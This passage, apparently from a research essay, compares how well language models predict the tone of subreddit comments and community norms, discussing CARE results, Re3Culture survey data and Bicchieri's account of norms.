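| Article only | 63% | 41% | 59% | 36% |
| Article and subreddit's name | 62% | 40% | 63% | 42% |
| Article, name and description, with step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 37% | 62% | 38% |

The subreddit's name helped the newer model a little and the older one not at all. Matching the tone was clearly harder. Room for improvement was limited, because even the most upvoted real comment scored only 68% on attitude, while randomly chosen tones scored 40%.

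Giving the models a subreddit's name helped more when results were averaged over many articles. Both models got better at predicting which subreddits were generally more negative. They could roughly predict what a community was like, but not how it would react to a given event. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the name improved its match on tone in 95 subreddits but worsened it in 75. A model given the information that someone is Korean might similarly predict the average opinion correctly but get the particular case wrong.

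CARE's geographic coverage is of limited help here. Wen and colleagues do not report whether the models did better on subreddits about places than on those about topics, and they decline to attribute the uneven gains to culture, topic or geography because they lack the expertise. All the comments are in English, so those from a subreddit about a country where few people speak English at home may come largely from expatriates and visitors. Subreddits for English-speaking countries avoid this problem, and *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) uses Reddit's place-based communities to study dialect in New Zealand.

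Unlike Reddit's archives, Re3Culture records both participants' own answers and the answers they thought their community expected. On Bicchieri's account, such beliefs about others' expectations are part of what makes a norm. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so a dataset that doesn't say which question people answered could mislead a model about people's own views or about what they think their community expects.

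Yao and colleagues also had language models simulate members of each culture. In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they personally valued. The researchers count this as a weakness because perceived expectations can be stereotyped or out of date. It is a weakness for predicting private opinions, but a norm can persist even when it rests on outdated beliefs, as long as people still share them. The same model might therefore give a visitor fairly good advice about how to behave at dinner while misjudging what the other guests privately think.

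The survey on r/ChangeMyView came close to measuring the same thing, but it asked members to predict what the moderators would do, not what other members expected. A survey that also asked what other members expected, and that covered several subreddits, including some for particular countries, could be compared directly with Re3Culture.
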